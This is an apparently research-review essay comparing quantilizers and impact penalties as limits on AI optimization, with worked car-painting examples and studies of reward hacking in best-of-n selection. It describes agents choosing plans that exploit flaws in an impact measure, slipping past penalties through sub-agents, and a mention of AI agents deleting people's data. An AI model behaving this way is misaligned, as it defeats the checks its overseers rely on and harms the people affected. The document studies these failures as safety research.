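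Both limits also depend on knowing what would have happened by default. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the same result can take very different amounts of optimization. The commenter thinks finding the right default distribution is essentially the whole problem. Designers of impact measures face a similar problem when they choose a baseline.

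The default must also reflect the world as it is. The simplest version of Yudkowsky's measure counts every possible state of the world equally. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* points out that people have already improved the world to suit themselves, so a trajectory unrelated to their preferences would typically be far worse than what happens with no agent. If an agent wants a city to stay intact, the simple measure assigns it an enormous amount of optimization even if it does nothing, because almost any random arrangement of the same atoms would be rubble. Measured against an inaction baseline, an agent that does nothing has zero impact.

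### Optimization as computation or search

If optimization instead means the amount of computation or search, a limit on it can leave impact unlimited. *Measuring Optimization Power* describes a single switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. An agent can set it with practically no thought, so no reasonable cap on computation would prevent this, yet no act could have a larger impact. Measuring optimization by improbability doesn't help much here either. If both positions are equally likely by default, setting the switch takes only one bit of optimization power, and a 0.5-quantilizer could make the destruction of the world certain.

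In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky suggests measuring intelligence as a system's optimization power divided by the resources it used. A commenter adds that if resources are ignored, the "best" algorithm is usually an exhaustive search. Two agents could therefore bring about the same improbable result, with the same impact, using very different amounts of computation. A cap on computation set between those amounts would stop only the agent that used more, while an impact penalty would treat both the same.

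### A base distribution weighted by impact

One proposal puts an impact measure inside a quantilizer. It came up in an online discussion about how to choose the base distribution. Taylor had suggested human behaviour, but a very accurate model of a person might predict a single action with near certainty, leaving a quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. One participant suggested varying the circumstances slightly, for example by reordering a list of options or changing the room temperature. Another suggested replacing the model of people with a base distribution that uses each action's AUP penalty to make low-impact actions the most likely.

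The proposal didn't specify a formula. Suppose the base probability is proportional to 2⁻ᴿ, so that each extra unit of impact halves it. For the four ways to paint a car, listed from the highest score to the lowest, the results are:

| Method | Impact | Human base | 0.2-quantilizer, human base | Impact-weighted base | 0.2-quantilizer, impact-weighted base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanomachines | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.05% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
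| Professional | 3 | 4.99% | 24.95% | 14.3% | 71.4% |
| Spray gun | 2 | 15% | 75% | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| Brush | 1 | 80% | 0% | 57.1% | 0% |
| **Average impact** | | 101 | 502 | 1.6 | 2.7 |

Like a quantilizer, this agent chooses randomly and is subject to the 1/q bound. Its base distribution comes from the impact measure and makes actions with a large measured impact extremely rare, even if people take them fairly often. The agent also has little reason to pursue tiny reductions in impact. A plan with an impact of 0.0001 is only about 0.06% more likely under this base distribution than one with an impact of 0.001, whereas a maximizer with an impact penalty might go to great lengths to reduce its impact from 0.001 to 0.0001.

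Someone in the discussion asked what advantage this had over ordinary reinforcement learning with an AUP penalty. The proposer replied that the agent would be mild inside its algorithm as well as in its effects on the world. This might avert problems with inner optimizers (parts of a trained system that do their own optimizing). The proposer had not thought much further about how the agent would behave.

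The hybrid also has the weaknesses of both methods. If the measure assigns the same impact to every action, all actions get equal weight and the base distribution is uniformly random. If the measure overlooks some kind of harm, the base distribution doesn't make that harm any rarer. A human base distribution has an advantage here, because people usually avoid damaging their neighbours' property whether or not anyone measures it. The 1/q bound still covers unmeasured harm, but it is reassuring only if actions drawn from the base distribution cause little of that harm.

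The weighting could also fail if high-impact plans vastly outnumber low-impact ones. Suppose there are 1,000 plans with an impact of 1 and a trillion with an impact of 20. Each high-impact plan is about 500,000 times less likely than each low-impact one, but together the high-impact plans have more than 99.9% of the probability. Designers could use a steeper formula, but most random low-impact actions probably accomplish nothing. The agent might then need a very small q to do anything useful, which would make the 1/q bound very weak.

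A natural remedy is to multiply the human base probabilities by the impact weights instead of replacing them. Gillen's version of the bound shows how much this weakens the guarantee on unmeasured harm. In the car example, the average weight under the human base is about 0.89 times the largest, so the reweighting makes any method at most 1.13 times as likely. After quantilizing with q = 0.2, unmeasured harm could be at most about 5.6 times what people would cause, compared with five times without the weights. The probability of the nanomachines, however, falls to almost zero. Developers could in principle produce this reweighted base with existing methods, because it is the optimum of training that rewards low impact and uses a KL penalty of the right strength to keep the model close to human behaviour.

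Nobody appears to have built or tested an impact-weighted quantilizer. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues suggested a related approach, starting from a policy with few side effects and then improving it. The closest tested system is probably Overman and Bayati's, but it always takes the action with the highest score after the penalty, so it has no equivalent of the 1/q bound.

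## Do the two limits work better together, and how strict should each be?

A designer can combine the two limits by subtracting an impact penalty from the task score and then quantilizing on the result instead of maximizing it. Quantilizing makes the agent unlikely to choose a rare plan that exploits a loophole in the impact measure, and the penalty lowers the ranking of common but damaging plans. MIRI had roughly this in mind in 2016, when it presented mild optimization as a precaution against flaws in impact measures. The combination still fails when a harm is both common and unmeasured. The designer also has to choose both q and the size of the impact budget.

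### Five ways to paint a car

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent has to paint a car and has five possible plans. For each plan, the base probability is how often people would choose it, u is its task score, and R is its measured impact. The true cost is the harm the plan does, which the agent doesn't take into account.

| Plan | Base probability | u | R | u − R/100 | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
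| Do nothing | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary paint job | 0.4 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Fast job that pollutes a river | Just under 0.1 | 0.95 | 20 | 0.75 | 10 |
| Self-replicating paint | 10⁻⁹ | 0.999 | 1,000 | −9.001 | 10⁶ |
| Plan that exploits a flaw in R | 10⁻⁹ | 0.999 | 0 | 0.999 | 10⁶ |

Different agents do the following:

| Agent | Usual choice | Average u | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
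| Base distribution | Nothing or an ordinary job | 0.455 | 1 |
| Maximizer of u | One of the two disasters | 0.999 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1-quantilizer on u | Polluting job | 0.95 | 10 |
| Maximizer of u − R/100 | Plan that exploits the flaw | 0.999 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1-quantilizer on u − R/100 | Ordinary job | 0.90 | 0.01 |

The three plans with the highest u together make up a tenth of the base distribution, and nearly all of that tenth is the polluting job. A 0.1-quantilizer on u therefore pollutes the river almost every time, whereas people do so one time in ten. Its expected harm is ten times that of the base distribution, the most the 1/q bound allows.

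The maximizer with an impact penalty rejects the polluting job and the self-replicating paint. But it chooses the plan that exploits the flaw, because that plan has a nearly perfect task score and no measured impact.

That plan also ranks first for the combined agent, but the agent chooses it only once in 100 million runs, which adds 10⁻⁸ × 10⁶ = 0.01 to the expected cost. In nearly every other run, it does an ordinary paint job. Best-of-10 sampling on the same penalized score would have an expected cost of about 0.06, because occasionally none of the ten samples is an ordinary paint job.

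Suppose the impact measure leaves out the river, so the polluting job has an R of 1 instead of 20. Its penalized score rises to 0.94, above the ordinary job's 0.89, and the combined agent pollutes almost every time. The quantilizer doesn't help because pollution is too common in the base distribution. Raising q to 0.5 would reduce pollution to one run in five, still twice as often as people pollute. To do better, the designers would have to fix the impact measure, the task score or the base distribution.

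Gillen, who favours soft optimization, gives another reason to combine the limits, which is that a quantilizer might become or build a maximizer. Gillen's best guess for preventing this is to use AUP to penalize policies that gain much more power than the quantilizer should. The quantilizer could still get around this penalty by using Armstrong's sub-agents.

### A test on simulated robots

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that resembles the painting example. A robot-control model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A simulator predicted the result of each sequence and scored it, giving equal weight to task progress and safety. The robot then carried out the sequence with the highest total score. The safety score counted violations of specific rules, such as touching an obstacle or a simulated human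 hand, so it was narrower than an impact measure, but it had the same role in the agent's objective.

The researchers deliberately added errors to the simulator that made the predictions, such as a robot arm that responded too strongly to commands. With accurate predictions, going from one candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 49.8% and cut the share of runs with a violation from 10.3% to 4.5%. With the errors, 75 candidates led to 47.0% of tasks being completed safely and 9.1% of runs having a violation. More search still helped slightly on average, but it did harm in some tasks. When the robot had to put a banana in place, for example, violations rose from 40% with five candidates to 80% with 50. This was one of the tasks the researchers picked out because the problem was severe, and each figure comes from only ten runs.

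Sometimes the simulator predicted a violation, but the sequence made enough progress on the task to be chosen anyway. A heavier penalty can prevent this. In other cases, the simulator failed to predict the violation. To isolate these cases, Khattar and colleagues discarded every sequence that the simulator predicted would be unsafe. With noisy predictions, the number of decisions that were still unsafe rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. A heavier penalty can't prevent these violations, for the same reason that it can't rule out the plan with an R of zero in the painting example.

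The researchers also tried a milder selection rule, which made high-scoring sequences more likely but didn't always take the top one. A parameter β controlled how strongly the rule favoured high scores. With 75 candidates, the best settings they highlighted had these results:

| Error in the simulator | Always take the top score: safe completion / violations | Milder rule: safe completion / violations |
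|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% / 7.8% | 53.0% / 5.2% (β = 16) |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% / 9.5% | 52.2% / 7.2% (β = 8) |
| Noisy object positions | 44.5% / 9.8% | 45.8% / 8.2% (β = 2) |

Mildness made a flawed safety score more useful, but the improvement was modest and no single β was best for every type of error. Adjusting the balance between safety and task progress was no more reliable. In one group of tasks near people, it raised safe completions under the milder rule from 34 to 43 out of 50, but across tasks where the simulated arm responded too weakly, it made both safety and completion worse.

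### Armstrong's "partial maximisers"

In *“How conservative” should the partial maximisers be?*, Armstrong argues that this difficulty is common to agents that pursue their objective less fully than a maximizer, including satisficers, low-impact agents, quantilizers and agents that make pessimistic assumptions. Designers know roughly how such agents behave at extreme settings, such as q close to 0 or equal to 1 for a quantilizer. Some setting in between should be better than either extreme, but which one depends on the true goal, which nobody can write down in full.

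Armstrong sketches two possible relationships between q and true value. In one, the best q is about 0.45, and true value collapses below 0.3. In the other, every q above 0.2 gives about the same result, and q can go as low as 0.05 before there are problems. Designers would want q above 0.3 in the first case and below 0.2 in the second, and they may not know which case they are in. Several values of q could also be good, with bad ones between them. Marklund and colleagues call their theorem about an intermediate level of optimization pressure "Goldilocks' Law", but the theorem doesn't provide a way to find that level either.

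Pessimism has the same problem. Suppose an AI finds a red button connected to nuclear weapons. Whether it should press the button depends on whether pressing it starts a launch or cancels one, and a general instruction to be cautious doesn't settle that.

A critical value of q needn't be visible as a large gap in the scores that the agent uses to rank its plans, though one commenter thought it always should be. In the painting example, the scores of the ordinary job and the polluting job differ by only 0.05, and that difference doesn't reveal the damage to the river.

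Armstrong's post described a low-impact agent as one that must not change the world too much. Turner replied that it was better to ask whether the agent drastically changes other agents' ability to achieve their goals, though Turner said the point wasn't important for the rest of the post. Turner also argued that an impact measure is good to the extent that it penalizes destroying people's ability to get what they want. Armstrong added a mention of other agents' power but kept "change to the world" as a broader term covering more proposals. Turner's definition gives designers a better idea of what a limit should protect, but it doesn't establish how strict the limit should be.

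The 1/q bound makes Armstrong's problem somewhat less serious for quantilizers. If unmeasured effects are only ever harmful, halving q can at most double the expected harm, because a 0.1-quantilizer is equivalent to a 0.5-quantilizer whose base distribution is a 0.2-quantilizer. A small change in q therefore can't cause a sudden jump in expected harm. The collapse in Armstrong's first case would require the plans near the cutoff to have large hidden benefits, which the agent loses when q falls. But designers who lower q gradually could still miss a growing risk of disaster if the disaster is too rare to show up in their tests.

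### Turner's method for choosing an impact budget

An impact budget doesn't have this smoothness, because a maximizer can switch abruptly from one plan to another. Suppose it maximizes u − R/N, where N is the budget. A plan with a higher score and a higher impact becomes preferable once N exceeds the extra impact divided by the extra score. The polluting job has 19 more units of impact than the ordinary job and a score that is 0.05 higher, so it wins once N exceeds 19/0.05 = 380. Without the plan that exploits the flaw, the choices would be:

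| Budget N | Choice |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.1 | Do nothing |
| About 1.1 to 380 | Ordinary job |
| 380 to 20,000 | Polluting job |
| Above 20,000 | Self-replicating paint |

Turner suggests starting with a very small budget and raising it slowly until the agent does the job well enough. This is safe only if the range of budgets that lead to reasonable plans is wide enough for the designers to stop before the agent chooses a catastrophic plan.

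Turner proves that designers can guarantee such a range if they know or can conservatively estimate four numbers. These are the lowest impact of any catastrophic plan, and the highest impact, highest score, and lowest score among the reasonable plans. Plans that score no better than a lower-impact alternative don't count, since the agent has no reason to choose them.

Let the task score run from 0 to 1. A catastrophic plan then can't beat doing nothing until N is at least as large as that plan's impact. The best reasonable plan beats every plan that scores below the reasonable range once N reaches the highest reasonable impact divided by the difference between the best and worst reasonable scores. It follows that

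(lowest N for a catastrophe) / (N that is enough for a reasonable plan) ≥ (impact ratio) × (difference in reasonable scores).

The impact ratio is the lowest catastrophic impact divided by the highest reasonable one. If it is 10 and the reasonable scores differ by 0.3, then once the budget is large enough for a reasonable plan, it can triple before there is any danger of a catastrophe. A tighter calculation includes the fact that a catastrophic plan must also beat the reasonable plans. If the worst reasonable plan scores 0.4, the factor rises from 3 to 4.5.

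The designers don't need to know how much the proxy overrates a catastrophic plan, because no plan can score above 1. But the guarantee covers only ratios, so they still need a safe starting budget. Turner suggests using the impact of making a single paperclip as both the starting budget and the size of each increase.

The method assumes that the impact measure assigns high impact to catastrophes and low impact to reasonable plans. The plan that exploits the flaw violates this assumption. Its R is zero, so it wins at every budget, and a maximizer would choose it on the first trial. A 0.1-quantilizer would almost never choose it, and its expected cost would stay at about 10 or less even if the designers set the budget at a million. Quantilizing therefore also limits the harm from a badly chosen budget.

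### Gillen's method for choosing q

Gillen's 2023 post proposes choosing q according to how reliable the proxy is. The simplest version goes back to Taylor. Suppose that, on average over ordinary plans, the proxy score differs from the true value by at most k. Quantilizing can multiply this average error by at most 1/q, so the agent's average true value is at least

average proxy score of the top fraction q − k/q.

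A smaller q raises the average score but also the possible error. For example, if proxy scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 under the base distribution, the top fraction q averages 1 − q/2. The guaranteed true value is highest when q = √(2k), provided this is at most 1. With k = 0.02, the best q is 0.2 and the guarantee is 0.8, compared with 0.48 for imitating the base distribution. With k = 0.005, the best q is 0.1 and the guarantee is 0.9. To justify halving q, the proxy has to be four times as accurate.

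Gillen's own version replaces the single proxy with a probability distribution over possible goals. It also needs a generalization bound, a statistical limit on how badly a learned model does on new examples of the same kind. The agent considers every goal that is still consistent with this bound after the agent shifts its choices away from ordinary plans, then chooses plans in the proportions that do best under the worst of those goals. In Gillen's small simulations, this sometimes produced a quantilizer. In other cases, the agent also avoided the highest-scoring plans because their estimated values were too uncertain.

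This approach could help with the harm that defeats the combined agent in the painting example. Pollution is common in the base distribution, so people who evaluate a few dozen ordinary plans will probably see it. If they count the damage to the river, they will estimate k at about 1, as large as the whole range of u. No value of q then guarantees a positive result, so the designers would know not to rely on the proxy. But if the evaluators don't know about the river, their estimate of k will be too small and the method will give a q that is too low.

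Generalization bounds can also be very loose. Gillen cites a bound of about 16% on the error rate of a program that recognizes handwritten digits, when the actual rate is about 1.8%. In the simple formula above, overestimating k ninefold makes q three times as large. This errs on the safe side but makes the agent less useful.

A commenter pointed out that almost any way of restraining an agent is optimal for some worst-case problem, so designers have to decide which problem to solve. Another worried that people would always be tempted to let the agent optimize a little more and would notice the damage too late. Gillen hoped that people would be less tempted to change q if it came from a theory instead of being set by hand.

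Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, find a similar tradeoff for language models. Their method samples n answers and returns a random one from the top 1/M according to the reward model, which is in effect a quantilizer with q = 1/M. They measure success by how often an answer beats one from the original model. Up to a constant factor, the method falls short of an ideal model by at most

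coverage gap + M × ε + 1/n.

The coverage gap reflects how much more often the ideal model gives certain answers than a model limited to an M-fold increase could, so it shrinks as M grows. The error rate ε is how often the reward model misjudges which of two ordinary answers is better. With ε = 0.01, the middle term is 0.1 when M is 10 and 0.5 when M is 50, which is very large for a success rate between 0 and 1. Unlike in ordinary best-of-n, taking more samples doesn't weaken this guarantee. But developers still have to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain more popular.

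### Tuning best-of-n with data

Developers who can measure the true quality of some answers can use those measurements to choose n. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) introduce a method for this, called HedgeTune, in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. It ranks a set of answers by proxy score. Each answer also has a true score, which might come from a more expensive reward model. If u now stands for an answer's percentile in this ranking, from 0 to 1, best-of-n selects answers with a density of n × uⁿ⁻¹. Developers can then calculate the expected true quality for any n and find where it stops rising. The same method can tune a softer version of best-of-n.

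In one test, the researchers made a proxy wrong about only the top 5% of 60,000 answers. When best-of-n chose from about 50 or more samples, a well-tuned softer rule had an expected true reward about 10% higher. If the proxy always disagrees with true quality, the best setting ignores the proxy.

True quality can have both a peak and a trough as n changes, although Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that it has at most one peak or trough. If the theorem held for every reward, the best n would be easy to find and Armstrong's case of several good settings would be impossible. For a counterexample, suppose the only good answers are those between the 50th and 99th percentiles and those above the 99.999th. If a good answer scores 1 and a bad one scores 0, best-of-n averages 0.49 at n = 1, 0.90 at n = 10, 0.01 at n = 1,000 and nearly 1 at n = 1,000,000.

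In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a narrower result that fits this example. As n changes in best-of-n, the true quality of the answers it picks can have no more peaks and troughs than true quality has as the proxy's ranking rises. Their method uses some of the labelled answers to choose a cap on n and the rest to check whether the cap helps. In their tests on public data from several kinds of task, failures among the highest-scoring answers were rare and occurred only in code generation.

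A separate experiment on mathematics problems varied what one reward model could see. When it saw each question with its answer, best-of-n did best at n = 64. When it saw only the answer, the best n was 4, and accuracy was about six percentage points lower at n = 256. The reward model and the answers were the same in both cases, so the best n for a reward model may shift after a small change in how developers use it.

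Designers also can't use data to certify an n much larger than the number of answers they tested. Gui and colleagues show that a flaw affecting the top fraction δ of answers has little effect until n is about 1/δ. In the painting example, designers would have to sample about a billion plans to have a good chance of seeing the one that exploits the flaw. Best-of-10 is safe from this plan because the plan is so rare, which is also why the designers probably won't find it in testing. Finding no problems at n = 10 would therefore give them no evidence about this risk if they later raised n to a billion.

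*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* and Sriraman and Block both describe methods that don't get worse as n grows. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead change the score by subtracting a penalty from answers that look unfamiliar. They train a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal features, and use its prediction error as the penalty. They then select the best of 512 answers from a small language model. These are the percentages of correct answers:

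| Score used for selection | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model and penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three benchmarks, even though Yu and colleagues trained the small network only on GSM8K. Combining the penalty with the reward model worked slightly better on GSM8K, but the penalty worked better alone on the other two. These results support Armstrong's view that the right degree of caution depends on the situation. They also show that some caution can be much better than none, even before anyone has found the best setting.

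### Which limit should researchers prioritize?

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, objects to any approach that depends on people choosing the right strictness. Demski compares this to giving people a slider with "safety" at one end and "capability" at the other, then having to persuade them to keep it close enough to "safety". Demski would prefer a theory that identifies the best setting, or ideally a method that makes an AI both more useful and safer. Gillen believes that choosing q from a generalization bound provides such a theory. It probably does so only in part, because the bound depends on people being able to judge the true value of ordinary plans.

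Demski prefers mild optimization to impact measures as a backup, though he acknowledges that the slider is a problem for both. An agent with an impact penalty can still optimize a slightly wrong objective extremely hard, so it may find a nearest unblocked strategy even if nobody can see a flaw in the measure. A slightly wrong penalty could also make the agent's objective worse, and Demski thinks a safety measure shouldn't carry that risk. In the chemical plant example, a penalty on the mass of waste favours a toxic reaction. However, mildness can also make things worse. Carey showed that maximizing sometimes has a better guarantee than quantilizing, and in the painting example the 0.1-quantilizer on u does ten times as much harm as the people it learned from.

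Demski also concedes that a mild optimizer could cause a catastrophe through negligence, where a low-impact agent would try hard to avoid one, but considers this problem more acceptable and manageable than nearest unblocked strategies. That may be true of very capable agents that search hard for loopholes. But in many of the recent cases where AI agents deleted people's data, the agent seems to have been careless rather than searching for an extreme plan. For agents like these, Demski's concession is a fairly strong reason to work on limiting impact.

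Gillen agrees with Demski's preference and thinks that most criticisms of impact measures don't apply to soft optimization. The main exception is Christiano's worry about a gradual loss of human control. Gillen would address this by using the first softly optimizing AGI to help find a more permanent solution to alignment, which would make it possible to build more powerful systems safely.

*Reframing Impact*, Turner's series of essays, makes a stronger case for impact measures. It argues that an impact measure would be the first proposed safeguard that might stop a powerful agent with an imperfect objective from "ruining things" without any assumptions about that objective. It names quantilizers as the most plausible alternative. The claim assumes a successful impact measure, which would have to recognize every catastrophe as high-impact. A quantilizer doesn't need such a measure, but it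 needs a base distribution that is already fairly safe.

Turner has also listed reasons to doubt that work on impact measures will help. The list was a response to Oliver Habryka, who had recommended a grant for Turner's research but thought impact measures very unlikely to lead to much concrete progress on the core problems of alignment. Turner's reasons included the following:

- Solving the problem of impact probably wouldn't show how to give an AI the right values, or how to reach a stable and good future.
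- Low-impact agents might be much harder to make useful.
- A measure might miss large impacts if the agent can't predict consequences about as well as a person.
- Developers under competitive pressure might not want to pay for the extra computation, or to spend time raising the budget slowly.

Turner later accepted that low-impact AGI can't do very ambitious things, at least for now, but said this was beside the point. Turner was most interested in impact measures as a way to understand how agents affect one another, and expected some of the findings to be useful elsewhere in alignment. This is a good reason to study impact even if no powerful AI ever uses an impact penalty, but it doesn't show that such a penalty would be a better safeguard than mildness.

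Competition between developers is a problem for both limits, because a looser setting usually makes an agent more useful in the short term. Turner imagines a world where people know how to build powerful AI but not how to align it, and rely on low-impact agents while they look for a way out. In that world, the first developer to set the budget too high or abandon the impact measure could cause a catastrophe, however careful the others had been. The same could happen if one developer lowered q too far.
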